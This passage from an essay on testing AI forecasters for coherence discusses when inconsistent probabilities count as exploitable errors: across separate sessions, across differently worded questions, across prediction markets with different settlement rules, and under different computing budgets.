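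The forecaster usually has the resources to correct its drift. Kim and colleagues tried showing a model some independent answers first, and they also fine-tuned their models to keep their predictions stable. The fine-tuning reduced the average drift on every dataset for both models. But if only a long series of trial runs on each question reveals the direction of the drift, the trader may need more resources than the forecaster used, and then the drift is excused.

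### Whether separate sessions count as one reasoner

If Ann prices A at 0.60 and Bob prices not-A at 0.60, a trader can sell Ann a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, sell Bob one that pays 1 if A is false, and keep 0.20 either way. Ann and Bob disagree, but neither has made a mistake. In most tests of AI forecasters, each question is answered in a separate session, without access to the answers from other sessions. Whether a contradiction between sessions is an error depends on whether they are more like Ann and Bob or more like one person who answers twice.

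Andrews and Sarkar used separate sessions to imitate ordinary use, in which different people ask questions with no shared context. They add that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to any "true" beliefs. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as weather forecaster, and testing for coherence only within that role, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. That seems right, since a session told to argue for an investment ought to give different answers from one told to argue against it.

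When the role and the information are the same, the case for treating the forecasts as one reasoner's is stronger. The logical induction criterion applies to a table of prices and doesn't require that they come from a single reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm sets the prices by simulating many traders who disagree. The betting argument depends instead on who would have to honour the prices. If a company publishes all the forecasts under one name and would have to honour them, that company loses the 0.20 the trader gains.

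The verdict also depends on who uses the forecasts. Inconsistency between sessions doesn't harm a person who asks one question, but it does harm an insurer who adds up a thousand answers. A tester can therefore report two verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B is almost blameless when it answers all 14 questions about a stock in a single query, and exploitable when it answers them in 14 sessions. In the second case the fault lies with the whole system, including its operator, who could have put related questions together or given each session a record of earlier answers.

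The sessions must also have the same evidence. Suppose a forecaster with web access gives A a probability of 0.40 in the morning and, after an announcement at noon, gives not-A a probability of 0.45. The prices add up to 0.85, but there is no Dutch book because nobody could have bought both tickets at once. Even simultaneous sessions may retrieve different pages, so a tester who wants to treat them as one reasoner should give them all the same documents, as Andrews and Sarkar did with their lists of past returns.

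### Whether the asker's wording is evidence

A model may have good reason to respond to wording. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* considers a training text by two authors who write equal amounts. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it. Suppose the first author writes in a formal style 60 percent of the time and the second does so 40 percent of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.60 after a formal prompt and 0.40 after an informal one. A trader can buy a ticket on the claim at the lower price, sell one at the higher price and keep 0.20, whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not close the gap, because the model already predicts the text perfectly.

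The paper answers that people who put questions to a deployed model choose their style freely, so the style is no evidence of whether the claim is true. It applies the law of one price only to wordings that the deployer has declared to have the same meaning. This is convincing for the language or format of a question, and for one of the notes that Andrews and Sarkar added. That note mentioned that the asker's phone battery was at 70 percent, and it significantly increased the arbitrage profit.

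The case for treating two questions as equivalent is less convincing when their wording carries information. "Will the minister resign over the forged letters?" shows that someone believes there are forged letters, and a forecaster that hadn't heard of them should probably raise its estimate. A deployer can't remove that information by declaring the two questions equivalent.

The tester can remove most of this excuse by telling the forecaster, in every session, that a random draw chose the wording and the accompanying note from a fixed list. The forecaster then has no reason to infer anything from them, and any steady shift that remains is condemned. The forecaster can find such a shift itself by rewriting the question in neutral terms and answering that version too, which takes about one extra answer. None of the tests described here included such a warning, so some of the wording effects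 they measured may have a partial excuse.

### Who decides that two questions are equivalent

Two questions can look identical but have different answers. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* gives the example of markets on the day's highest temperature in New York. Kalshi settles its market with readings from Central Park, while Polymarket uses LaGuardia Airport, where the temperature is often different. Such questions can also differ in cut-off times and in rules for cancellations and disputes.

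A dispute over the 2026 Super Bowl shows how much can depend on such details. Kalshi and Polymarket both let people bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the halftime show, where she danced but may not have sung. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi found the case ambiguous and settled at the last prices before trading stopped, $0.26 for "Yes" and $0.74 for "No". Polymarket's market resolved to "Yes", which traders then disputed. According to the newsletter Event Horizon, Kalshi's full rules excluded celebrities who danced in the background without visibly singing or playing an instrument, while Polymarket's required only that she "performs live and in person". A trader who thought the two questions were the same might have bought "Yes" on Kalshi and "No" on Polymarket, expecting to collect a dollar either way. That trader would have received $0.26 from Kalshi and, if the "Yes"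 stood, nothing from Polymarket.

A forecaster would have been right to give these two questions different probabilities, but a tester who had labelled them as paraphrases would have recorded an error. An automatic check on the links between questions, like the one Paleka and colleagues used, therefore needs each question's full rules as well as its headline. The forecaster must also see the full rules before it can fairly be blamed for treating the questions as the same or as different.

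Human review helps in interpreting a gap, though it doesn't remove all doubt. *Semantic Non-Fungibility* found that prices for equivalent markets on different sites still differed by 2 to 4 percent on average, which it attributes to the cost of trading across sites. A language model has no such costs, so a steady gap of that size between its answers would need another explanation.

The method of pricing the parliamentary rule also works here. The tester can ask the forecaster for the probability that the two questions will resolve differently. If it gives 0.02 but prices the questions at 0.60 and 0.50, a trader can sell the 0.60 ticket, buy the 0.50 ticket, and buy a ticket on "they resolve differently" for 0.02. The trader takes in 0.08 and never owes anything on balance when the tickets settle. A forecaster that gives 0.15 can't be exploited this way, but it has made a forecast about the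 rules, which the tester can check against how such pairs resolve. This lets the forecaster, rather than the tester, decide whether the questions are equivalent, which seems better than relying on a label that neither the rules nor the forecaster supports.

### Whether a model allowed more computing forfeits excuses

If the forecaster's own budget determines which errors are excused, a larger budget excuses fewer of them. A laptop with a suitable program can factor a sixty-digit number in seconds. A model that must answer immediately can be excused for giving 0.25 to each possible last digit of the smallest prime factor, but a model with an hour and permission to run code cannot. Andrews cites a finding that models which use more reasoning tokens comply substantially better with the axioms of rational choice, so extra time can help them.

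This standard seems to reward thinking less, since a forecaster that thinks for one second is excused for errors that would be condemned if it had thought for an hour. To reduce this problem, the tester should judge a model by the time it was allowed, even if it used less, and should report that time with the verdict. "No contradictions that a one-second search can find" is then a modest claim, and a buyer who needs a stronger one can pay for a slower forecaster. A forecaster that thinks for less time will often be less accurate too, and accuracy scores are not adjusted for thinking time.

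More computation takes away a forecaster's excuse for inconsistency only if the forecaster has some way of using it to become more consistent. Four rounds of patching with ArbitrageForecaster on the negation check took 16 answers to produce a single forecast, and didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks. A forecaster with 16 times the budget should therefore be compared with what a known method, such as answering related questions together, could have achieved in that time. It would be unfair to expect it to have avoided every error that a search of the same length could find.

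Anyone who treats many sessions as one reasoner must also add up their computing budgets. A thousand one-minute sessions use almost 17 hours of computing, and a program that knows how the questions are related can check all 499,500 pairs of answers for consistency almost at once. An operator who excuses inconsistent answers because each had a one-minute budget therefore can't also present them as the view of a single forecaster.
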